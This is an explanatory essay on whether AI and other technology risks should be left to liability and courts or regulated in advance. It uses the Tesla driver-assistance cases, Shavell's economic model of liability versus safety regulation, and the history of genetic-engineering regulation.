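# Criteria for Leaving AI Risks Without Advance Regulation

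## What it means to leave a risk without advance regulation

Advance (ex ante) regulation imposes binding duties before any harm occurs, such as licensing, prior approval, mandatory testing and design standards. After-the-fact (ex post) remedies, such as damages, injunctions, recalls and fines, follow harm or a breach of general law. Governments have mostly relied on ex post remedies for digital technology, though artificial intelligence (AI) has unsettled the consensus behind that approach. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024), legislators from the 1990s onwards held providers liable only once a breach of law had occurred, and kept strict advance duties for exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

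Governments have applied both approaches to much the same harm from driver-assistance software, a crash while the car is steering and the driver is not paying attention. The European Union requires approval before drivers may use such software. According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026, and drivers in the Netherlands may now take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain fully responsible. EU member states may vote on the system as early as 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). The RDW also reviews design changes. The software could at first exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW approved a set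 of changes Tesla had requested, including a 10% cap.

Prior approval depends on what the regulator knows, and much of that comes from the applicant. Tesla gave the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, its own safety statistics, which independent researchers consulted by Reuters consider misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister nevertheless refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*), and the RDW denies that the data misled it. Tesla also pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026).

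In the United States carmakers certify their own vehicles, and nobody had to approve Tesla's older Autopilot system before drivers used it. The law dealt with it later, through a lawsuit. On 25 April 2019 a driver in Florida with Autopilot switched on bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.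 They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

The two products are years apart, so this comparison can't show which approach makes cars safer. The Dutch authority could refuse the software before anyone died, while the Florida verdict came more than six years after a death. But the court could order compensation, which approval never does. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) argues more generally that advance regulation of risk tends to fix a technology so that people can keep using it, handles hard-to-quantify harms poorly, and usually does little for people already injured. The versions now common in AI law also lack the feedback that a stream of lawsuits provides.

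### What the courts can still do

The liability rule determines what a victim can recover. Under negligence, whoever caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were, which is the usual rule for activities like blasting with explosives. Product liability covers harm from defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. In American law it mixes the other two rules, since courts generally apply strict liability to manufacturing defects but ask whether a design or warning was reasonable.

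All three rules are supposed to deter as well as compensate, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on conditions that the economist Steven Shavell set out in the 1980s, such as whether the company can afford to pay.

The rules also have gaps. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that US federal law poorly defines liability for software. Licence agreements and private settlements decide many disputes. The paper quotes two legal scholars, Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, who knew of no court that had treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not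 the company. The later Miami verdict suggests that civil courts, at least, are willing to hold a carmaker partly responsible. Before a government says it is leaving the risks of other kinds of software to the courts, it should check that the courts have a rule to apply.

### Restraint, immunity and inaction

Restraint is a deliberate decision not to impose advance regulation on an identified risk. It ordinarily leaves liability in place, so a company needs no permit but must answer for harm it causes. Most serious arguments for restraint assume that the threat of liability is real.

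Immunity goes further by also removing some or all of the remedies available after harm occurs. The best-known example is Section 230, the American statute that shields internet platforms from most claims over what their users post. A much narrower Florida senate bill, which stalled in committee in March 2026, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in particular circumstances. One can reasonably hold that Tesla should need no prior approval and still oppose that bill. The case against it is stronger where no approval regime exists, because lawsuits are then the main safeguard.

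A risk can go without regulation because lawmakers chose restraint or because they made no decision about it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes American national policy on AI as "largely stalled". The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have forced restraint on the states. Congress rejected it, leaving the country without a coherent national framework. In doing so, Congress did not decide whether any particular AI risk needed regulation.

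The distinction between restraint and inaction is useful in practice. A legislature that chooses restraint presumably has reasons, for example that the harm will be small or that victims will be able to sue. Other people can check five years later whether those reasons still hold, whereas inaction leaves them no reasons to check.

### The case for precaution

Two positions with opposite defaults dominate arguments about new technology. One is the precautionary principle, a family of views which hold that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protection. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sorts these views by strength. The weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.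 He considers this form close to a truism, but a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before they will change anything. It also allows the response to grow with the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only research, somewhat better evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and stronger evidence controls.

The strong form is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it reverses the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, requires whoever proposes an activity to make the case for its safety. The legal scholar Richard Stewart describes a range of versions, from weak to strict. A regulator might merely refuse to let uncertainty block regulation, or keep an activity some margin below the level at which harm has appeared. It might require the best available safety technology unless the proponents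 can show that there is no appreciable risk. The strictest version prohibits the activity until they show this.

The burden of proof matters so much because it settles who loses when nobody knows the answer, and with a new technology nobody knows the answer for some time. There is a decent argument for placing it on the developer, who is in the best position to produce the information. (The Dutch dispute shows the catch: the developer is also in the best position to choose flattering information.)

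The other good argument for precaution is that it works as insurance. Sunstein accepts that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, even though it will probably never happen. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. Governments also have a record of moving too slowly on real hazards, such as asbestos.

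### The case for permissionless innovation

The standard statement of the opposing position is *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) by Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Thierer defines permissionless innovation as letting people try out new technologies by default, with society dealing with problems if and when they develop. Under this approach, whoever wants to stop an experiment bears the burden of proof.

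Thierer's best argument is that advance regulation prevents experiments whose benefits we then never see. If a regulator approves a dangerous product, the victims are visible and somebody gets the blame, but nobody can identify the people who would have been helped by a product that a rule kept from existing. His main example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. Officials probably meant well and could not imagine what they were holding back, which became apparent only after the restriction was lifted. The Mercatus Center's revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* adds an example from medicine. Tim Chang, a venture capitalist, had never backed a company whose product needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration. This shows that approval requirements deter investment, but not whether the missing products would have been any good.

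The revised edition also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who applied the argument to safety as much as to wealth. He argued that existing hazards keep hurting people until someone finds better ways of doing things, and that a society will find fewer of these if it forbids any trial without prior proof of success. Thierer also worries about who gains from regulation. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he mentions the suspicion that AI companies want rules that will keep competitors out.

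Thierer expects the common law, consumer protection agencies and product lawsuits to deal with harms as they arise, so he is not arguing for immunity. But his position depends on mistakes being correctable. The revised edition approvingly quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who describes mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". That description fits a failed website or a faulty gadget well enough. Thierer also asks for clear evidence of actual harm before any preventive restriction, but when a harm happens all at once and cannot be undone, that evidence comes too late to help prevent it.

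### Sunstein's objection, and a narrower precaution

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation also creates risks. Requiring long tests for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives other patients of good ones, which is known as the drug lag. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A costly limit on arsenic in drinking water could close local suppliers and send people to private wells with more arsenic. If the possibility of harm is enough to forbid an action, it also forbids both regulating and doing nothing. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks, usually the new and vivid ones, and feel losses more keenly than forgone gains.

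Defenders of precaution reply that the risks of acting and not acting are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, compares drilling more offshore oil wells, which it considers potentially catastrophic, with saving energy, which it believes carries no appreciable risk. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, uses American chemicals law to argue that even the strong form of the principle can give practical direction. Both replies have some force, but both compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting, which is roughly what Sunstein wanted regulators to do.

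Sunstein gives a better answer in later work. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, confines special precaution to harms that are irreversible or catastrophic. The reasoning for irreversible harm comes from finance, where an option is a right to do something later if it proves worthwhile. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that a regulator who is unsure about an irreversible loss should be willing to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it.

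Whether a precaution is worth taking before a risk is confirmed depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a feared harm is real, and a year's research will settle the matter. The harm would cost 100 and be irreversible. A precaution costing 5 today would make it possible to prevent the harm later for another 20, if the research confirms the danger. Waiting without the precaution costs 10 on average, a tenth of 100. Taking the precaution costs 7 on average, which is 5 plus a tenth of 20, so it is the better choice. If the damage could instead be repaired afterwards for 30, waiting would cost only 3 on average and would be better than taking the precaution, even though the harm is just as likely.

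Irreversibility needs careful handling because, in a sense, every loss is irreversible. Sunstein points out that even a five-year delay to an oil project loses something for good. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives separate reasons for extra care with catastrophes: people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from enormous losses, and politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. It also matters whether the probabilities are known, which is risk, or unknown, which is uncertainty.

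The charge of paralysis does not apply to the narrower principle when the worst that regulation can do is cause delay and expense. It still partly applies when regulating and not regulating could both end very badly, as the choice between nuclear power and a warming climate shows. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that AI can raise choices of this kind. It recommends weighing the worst case of releasing a system against the worst case of withholding it, and intervening when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. This rule is sensible, but it omits the hardest part, which is how to recognise when that point has been reached.

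### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why governments so easily miss the moment to regulate. Early in a technology's life they could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Both general positions face this problem. Precaution requires governments to make judgments when the evidence is thin, while permissionless innovation lets them postpone those judgments until businesses and habits have grown up around the technology.

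The dilemma describes what usually happens, so *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, looks for ways to overcome it, as Collingridge did. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. For instance, a system made of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large and specialised ones.

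If that is right, a government that leaves a risk alone should monitor both how bad the harm looks today and how fast the technology is becoming hard to change, since waiting is of little use once it is too late to act. For AI, this raises the questions of which risks governments can safely leave to after-the-fact remedies and what evidence should make them change their minds.

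## When liability alone is enough: the economic model

The standard economic treatment of the choice between liability and regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. It compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

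### Shavell's four determinants

People who create a risk usually know more about it than regulators do, which favours liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in their backyard, who knows far more than any official about the chance that it will land on the neighbour's garage. Under liability, that person has a reason to use this knowledge when deciding how careful to be, because they must pay for any damage. Regulators may know more when judging a risk takes medical or ecological expertise, as with many pollutants.

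It is less clear who has the advantage with AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance rules can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in use, and that scholars should pay more attention to remedies after the fact. This is a fair argument against relying on advance rules alone. Liability would still compensate victims of such harms, but the argument for it as a deterrent is weaker, because a developer who also can't foresee a harm won't know what precautions to take.

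A party is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay in full for the harm it causes. A company worth $1 million can lose at most $1 million in court, even if it does $1 billion of damage, so harm beyond the first $1 million adds nothing to the threat of a lawsuit. Such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, gives the example of a person with $10,000 who buys cover against a $100,000 liability, and who is mostly paying for protection against $90,000 of losses they could never have paid themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability and finds that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

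A government could also respond to this problem by taxing the risk instead of setting safety rules. A company with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm could afford a tax of $10,000, the expected harm, although it could pay for only a tenth of the actual harm. Courts can also hold a richer party responsible, such as a contractor for its subcontractor. The equivalent for AI would be to make the company that supplies an AI model liable for accidents at the firms that build on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that more liability directly increases spending on safety but also cuts profits along the supply chain, which leaves less to spend. In one version of the paper's economic model, the supplier raises its fees to cover the liability, and nobody invests more in safety.

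The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability in much the same way as the inability to pay. The person who felled a tree is easy to identify, but a cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes. Some harms are also spread so thinly that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, note that it is hard to work out whose conduct caused a harm involving AI, because many companies may contribute to one system and its decisions can be opaque.

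Larger damages can make up for lawsuits that are never brought. If injurers pay in only one case out of four, a court that awards four times the harm restores the full incentive to be careful. Shavell considers this the main economic justification for punitive damages, and he thinks such damages usually do more harm than good against a party whose accidents everyone notices. That lends some support to the attorneys general who objected to the size of the Florida verdict against Tesla, since fatal crashes seldom go unnoticed. Multiplying damages does not help if the company could not pay for the original harm.

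Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because the legal system incurs costs only when something goes wrong, while inspectors must check compliance whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell supposes an accident probability of about 0.0003 and legal costs of $200 per accident. Liability then costs about six cents per party on average, and few inspections are that cheap. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* also considers lawsuits the better tool for very improbable events. But some of these events are among the worst, and the company may be unable to pay for the harm, so low probability alone is not a good reason to leave a risk to the courts.

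### The model

Shavell's 1983 paper models most of this formally, except administrative cost, which he discusses separately. Each party spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes harm h, which differs between parties, and each party knows its own h.

For society as a whole, the best level of care is the one that minimises

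x + p(x)·h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party facing liability minimises something else:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y).

Here q is the probability that the victim sues, h is the harm, and y is the party's assets. A party that is sued pays min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and its assets, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company has $60,000, would cause $100,000 of harm in an accident, and would have a 50% chance of being sued. Its expected payment after an accident is $30,000, so it takes only as much care as would be right for an accident that causes $30,000 of harm.

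The regulator in this model has enough power but too little information. It knows how potential harm varies across the group but not how much harm each party could do, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. The best standard is the one that suits the average party. Relatively safe parties then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones spend too little. Liability avoids this mistake because it leads parties who could do more harm to take more care, at least until the harm exceeds their assets.

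Which approach is best depends on q and y:

- If victims always sue (q = 1) and every party can pay for all the harm it might cause, liability alone is best. The two formulas are then identical, so each party chooses the right level of care for its own circumstances, and a standard could only get in the way.
- If q or y is very low, regulation alone is best. The threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make even the most dangerous party do more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing to safety.
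- In between, both together are best. The regulator should set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the more dangerous parties will exceed it anyway for fear of being sued.

"Best" here means only best at preventing harm. The model gives no weight to compensating victims, so its second result is a reason to regulate but not to abolish lawsuits.

### Shavell's example

In his numerical example, harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, and the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), the formula that reproduces his results. A party that would cause harm h should then spend x = 10 ln(h/10) dollars on care. The average harm is $55,000, so a regulator acting alone should require everyone to spend $86.12.

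Shavell compares this standard with liability in two cases. In the more favourable case, each party has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued. In the less favourable case, each has $60,000 and a 50% chance. The table shows the care three of the parties would take. The bottom row, recomputed from the formula, shows the average total cost per party, including care and expected harm.

| Harm the party would cause | Best care | Liability alone: $80,000, 90% | Liability alone: $60,000, 50% | Regulation alone |
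|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69.1 | $68.0 | $62.1 | $86.1 |
| $55,000 | $86.1 | $85.1 | $79.2 | $86.1 |
| $100,000 | $92.1 | $88.8 | $80.1 | $86.1 |
| Average total cost | $94.6 | $94.7 | $99.4 | $96.1 |

Even ideal care leaves an average cost of $94.6. Regulation costs about $1.50 more than that. Liability costs only about 10 cents more in the favourable case but nearly $5 more in the unfavourable one, where the most dangerous party runs a one in 3,000 chance of an accident instead of the ideal one in 10,000. In an intermediate case that Shavell also considers, with assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the two approaches cost almost the same.

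In the unfavourable case, a regulator should keep the standard at $86.12. Liability then has no further effect on care, because no party would spend more than about $80 to avoid a lawsuit. In the favourable case, Shavell recommends combining liability with a standard of $70, which binds only the parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. But the same recomputation suggests that adding this standard to liability saves roughly a tenth of a cent per party, which is less than any real system of inspection would cost. Once administrative costs are counted, liability alone can therefore be the sensible choice even when q is well below 1 and some companies cannot pay in full.

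The model's other important simplification is that parties know their own risk. Shavell relaxes it by splitting the harm into a part that only the party knows, between $0 and $90,000, and a part that only the regulator knows, which is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Parties have $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and they expect the part they can't see to be $10,000 on average. If that part is actually zero, they are already taking more than enough care and the regulator should add nothing. If it is $10,000, the regulator should add a minimum standard of $70, and if it is $20,000, one of $81. So a regulator who discovers that a danger is worse than companies believe has a reason to introduce a rule, even if those companies are solvent and easy to sue. The argument assumes that the regulator can't just tell them, perhaps because the information is too technical. If it can, publishing the evidence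 might be enough.

Shavell suggests that the law already roughly follows this pattern. Ordinary accidents between neighbours and strangers are left mainly to the courts, while heavy regulation covers nuclear power, drugs and carcinogens, which can do more damage than a company could pay for or leave victims unsure whom to sue. Most risky activities are subject to both liability and regulation, and a company that has complied with the regulations can generally still be sued. He warns against reading too much into this match between the model and the law, since interest groups also shape these choices.

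The need for liability also depends on whether the victims are customers. If buyers can see how dangerous each company's product is, they will pay less for the dangerous ones, and Shavell shows that companies then take proper care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk, they can't reward a careful company, so liability is necessary. Victims who aren't customers have no such influence. Naibel Benavides Leon, who died in the Florida crash, was not in the Tesla, so its price and its reputation among buyers did not protect her.

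### When nobody knows what the courts will require

Shavell's basic model uses strict liability. Much of the law instead uses negligence, under which a company must guess what a court will later consider careful enough. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows that this uncertainty can distort behaviour even if the company can pay in full and every victim sues.

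Suppose a company is already taking the right amount of care, so that spending one more dollar on it would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company thinks there is an even chance that a court would find its care inadequate, so it expects to pay for only half the harm, and the extra dollar saves it only 50 cents through fewer accidents. But the dollar also makes a finding of negligence less likely. If expected accident costs are $1,000 and the dollar lowers the chance of such a finding by a tenth of a percentage point, the company saves another $1. The total saving is $1.50, so the company will spend too much on care. If the dollar lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the total saving is 60 cents, and the company will spend too little.

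The effect of the extra dollar depends on how predictable the courts are. When companies know the legal standard fairly precisely, a little extra care takes them safely past it, so they tend to take too much. But a little extra care barely changes their chances of being held liable if they have almost no idea where the standard lies. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) contrast car accidents, which have a long line of precedents, with genetic engineering, then a new technology whose dangers and proper precautions nobody knew well. They would expect companies to take too little care with genetic engineering. Companies also take too little care if they expect the courts to be too lenient.

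An advance rule can correct this by setting a minimum level of care. This minimum rules out the lowest guesses about what courts will demand, so a company that was doing too little will do more. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the minimum should be lower than the level the regulator wants, because remaining uncertainty about the courts will push companies above it. If companies are already too careful, the same rule makes things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed a further, mild assumption.

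*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that under proposals to hold developers of the most capable models liable in negligence for their customers' misuse, judges and juries would define the standard of care. Developers could only guess at that standard until courts had decided a fair number of cases. By Kolstad and colleagues' reasoning, this uncertainty favours at least a modest minimum rule for the early years, which a legislature could reconsider once precedents accumulate.

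Strict liability would also remove the guesswork, since a court would need to establish only the harm and who caused it. Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much to sell. Under strict liability it pays for every accident it causes, and Shavell shows that it will then choose the right scale of activity as well as the right precautions. But strict liability doesn't help when companies can't pay or victims can't tell whom to sue.

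### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Parties in Shavell's model choose their care once, and nobody learns anything afterwards. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers land that a government can develop now or later, but can't restore once developed. Preserving the land has extra value if the government may learn more in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Sunstein later applied much the same reasoning to precaution.

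The argument doesn't automatically favour caution about technology, because regulation can be irreversible too. Suppose a rule would make companies spend 100 on equipment that has no other use. There is an even chance that the risk is real, in which case the rule would prevent 240 of harm, 40 of it in the first year. Acting now gains 20 on average (half of 240, minus the cost of 100). If a year's research would settle whether the risk is real, waiting is better. The government would then impose the rule only if the risk were real, gaining 100 (the remaining 200 of harm minus the cost) half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 50. This result depends on the first year's harm being small. If 150 of the 240 came in the first year, waiting would gain nothing, because the remaining 90 of harm would be less than the cost of the rule.

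Waiting is also useful only if it produces information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper assumed information would arrive over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With a new technology, much of the evidence comes from using it. This is the strongest economic argument for permissionless innovation, but it supports small trials more strongly than rapid deployment to everyone.

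*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how a company learns about a technology, such as AI, whose expansion may be impossible to reverse. The company learns by scaling up, which risks spreading something dangerous, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. The paper proposes a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company that chooses to grow more slowly than the cap allows presumably fears bad news, and anything that worries a company so inclined to take risks should worry the rest of society at least as much. In the model, this policy gives the best worst-case result. In practice, the regulator would have to measure scale reliably and keep up with the evidence, neither of which is easy.

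A cap of this kind is advance regulation, but in principle liability could serve the same purpose. A company that would have to pay in full for an irreversible loss has its own reason to wait and learn before risking one. Irreversibility therefore matters most in combination with the weaknesses in Shavell's model, when the loss exceeds the company's assets or nobody could prove who caused it. It also matters when a court can't put a sensible price on what was lost.

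### Harms that money can't repair, and harms to many people

Damages are hardest to set for deaths, serious injuries and irreplaceable things. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so damages for the death of a child or a retired person are low, and companies have too little reason to prevent such deaths. Raising the damages would improve deterrence but might pay families far more than they would have chosen to insure themselves for. Shavell suggests adding a fine paid to the state on top of the victim's damages. The fine is also imposed after the harm, so the fact that money can't repair some harms isn't by itself a reason for advance regulation.

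In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach consider cases in which potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk. They show that if compensation for death or serious injury is only partial, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and that the best policy may combine it with a safety standard.

Liability has several problems when one activity harms very many people. Measuring each person's losses is expensive, and Shavell expects that even class actions would probably cost more than the alternatives when industrial pollution continuously affects millions of people. If each person's loss is small, most will never sue, and q falls, though class actions can make small claims worth bringing. If each loss is large, the total may be far more than the company has, and a class action can't recover the shortfall. For example, a product that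 injures 100,000 people at $50,000 each creates $5 billion of liability, which would bankrupt most companies.

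## Genetic engineering: American restraint and European prior approval

The risks people first feared from genetic engineering met most of the conditions under which Shavell's model favours regulation over lawsuits. An altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory, multiply and make many people ill, and perhaps nobody could prove where it came from or pay for the damage. American scientists and officials imposed strict controls first and relaxed them as evidence came in. In the 1980s, when engineered products were nearly ready for sale, the United States decided against a new law for them. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, passed one in 1990 that required approval before anyone released or sold an engineered organism.

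### The research pause and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes they lacked, and on combining DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

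About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, so that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, setting four levels of laboratory security. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. They were binding on institutions that took NIH money but voluntary for companies.

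NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, based on specific evidence. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists reviewed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They concluded that the planned experiments could not turn it into an epidemic pathogen, because it had lost several traits it would need. That year biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working animal protein. In 1979 NIH scientists tested the tumour-virus fear directly by giving mice K-12 bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

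This was good evidence about a weakened strain in the laboratory, but not about a soil bacterium sprayed on a field. NIH was much slower to relax its rules on releasing engineered organisms. In 1986 its director still had to approve each release experiment the agency funded, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986).

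It also helped that the controls were NIH guidelines rather than legislation. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, when public fear was at its height, but passed none. NIH could therefore revise the guidelines each time the evidence improved, without asking Congress to repeal a law.

### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

The next dispute was over releasing engineered organisms into the environment. In 1983 NIH agreed to let University of California researchers treat potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. A federal judge stopped the experiment in May 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. That spring the Reagan administration set up a working group, whose conclusions became the Coordinated Framework. The group thought that existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides, plant pests and toxic substances were mostly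 adequate, though some microbes needed extra requirements under those laws. It preferred these laws to a new statute because agencies could apply them immediately and because engineered products had so many uses that no single law seemed to suit them all.

The policy was stricter than "no new law" suggests, because it still regulated some products in advance. If an agency reviewed a product, the developer had to demonstrate its safety to that agency before selling it. The framework showed restraint by leaving other products out of review.

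Officials first sorted products by use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled drugs, whether or not engineered organisms had made them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled microbial pesticides. For most other microbes, officials also asked whether the microbe combined genes from different genera (groups of closely related species) and, if not, whether any of its genes came from an organism that causes disease. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), handled plants and most agricultural pathogens.

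| Product or organism | What the 1986 framework required |
|---|---|
| Drugs, food additives, animal drugs | FDA review or licence, as for conventional products |
| Microbe released as a pesticide | EPA review |
| Other microbe combining genes from different genera | Notice to EPA before manufacture, followed by EPA review |
| Microbe engineered within one genus, with genes from a pathogen, for release | APHIS review for farm use; EPA review for other uses, under a rule EPA still had to propose |
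| Microbe engineered within one genus, no genes from a pathogen, for release | An informational report to EPA |
| The same microbe used only in a closed facility | Neither review nor report |
| Plant containing genetic material from a plant pest | APHIS permit before shipment or release |
| Plant engineered without such material | No APHIS permit or report, unless the plant was itself a pest |

Some of the definitions were generous. A microbe did not count as combining genera if its only foreign DNA was well-understood regulatory DNA, which controls other genes but codes for no product. K-12 did not count as a pathogen, although other strains of the same species cause disease, and organisms that might merely outcompete others did not count either. The committee that wrote the definitions conceded that no organism is completely predictable, and claimed only that an exempt organism was unlikely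 to be more hazardous than its unmodified parent.

Food from engineered plants was regulated more lightly than the plants themselves. The FDA regulated it like any other food, and developers still consult the agency only voluntarily before selling it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). According to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, a 1992 update made explicit the general principle that agencies should use their discretion to oversee a release only if its risk was "unreasonable", and should not treat a product differently because of the technique used to make it.

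### StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice

The two best-known failures of this system both ended in large payments. In 1998 EPA approved StarLink, a maize from Aventis CropScience that produced its own insecticide, but only for animal feed and industrial use. The insecticidal protein broke down slowly in tests that imitate digestion, as some food allergens do. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and Aventis gave up its approval within weeks. StarLink grew on less than 1% of American maize land, but grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms, so a small amount of it contaminated much more grain.

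Aventis and several food companies settled a consumer class action for $9 million in 2002. The following year, Aventis and a seed company settled with farmers who had grown non-StarLink maize for about $110 million. Government scientists tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no antibodies to the StarLink protein, but EPA's scientific advisers did not think this ruled out an allergy.

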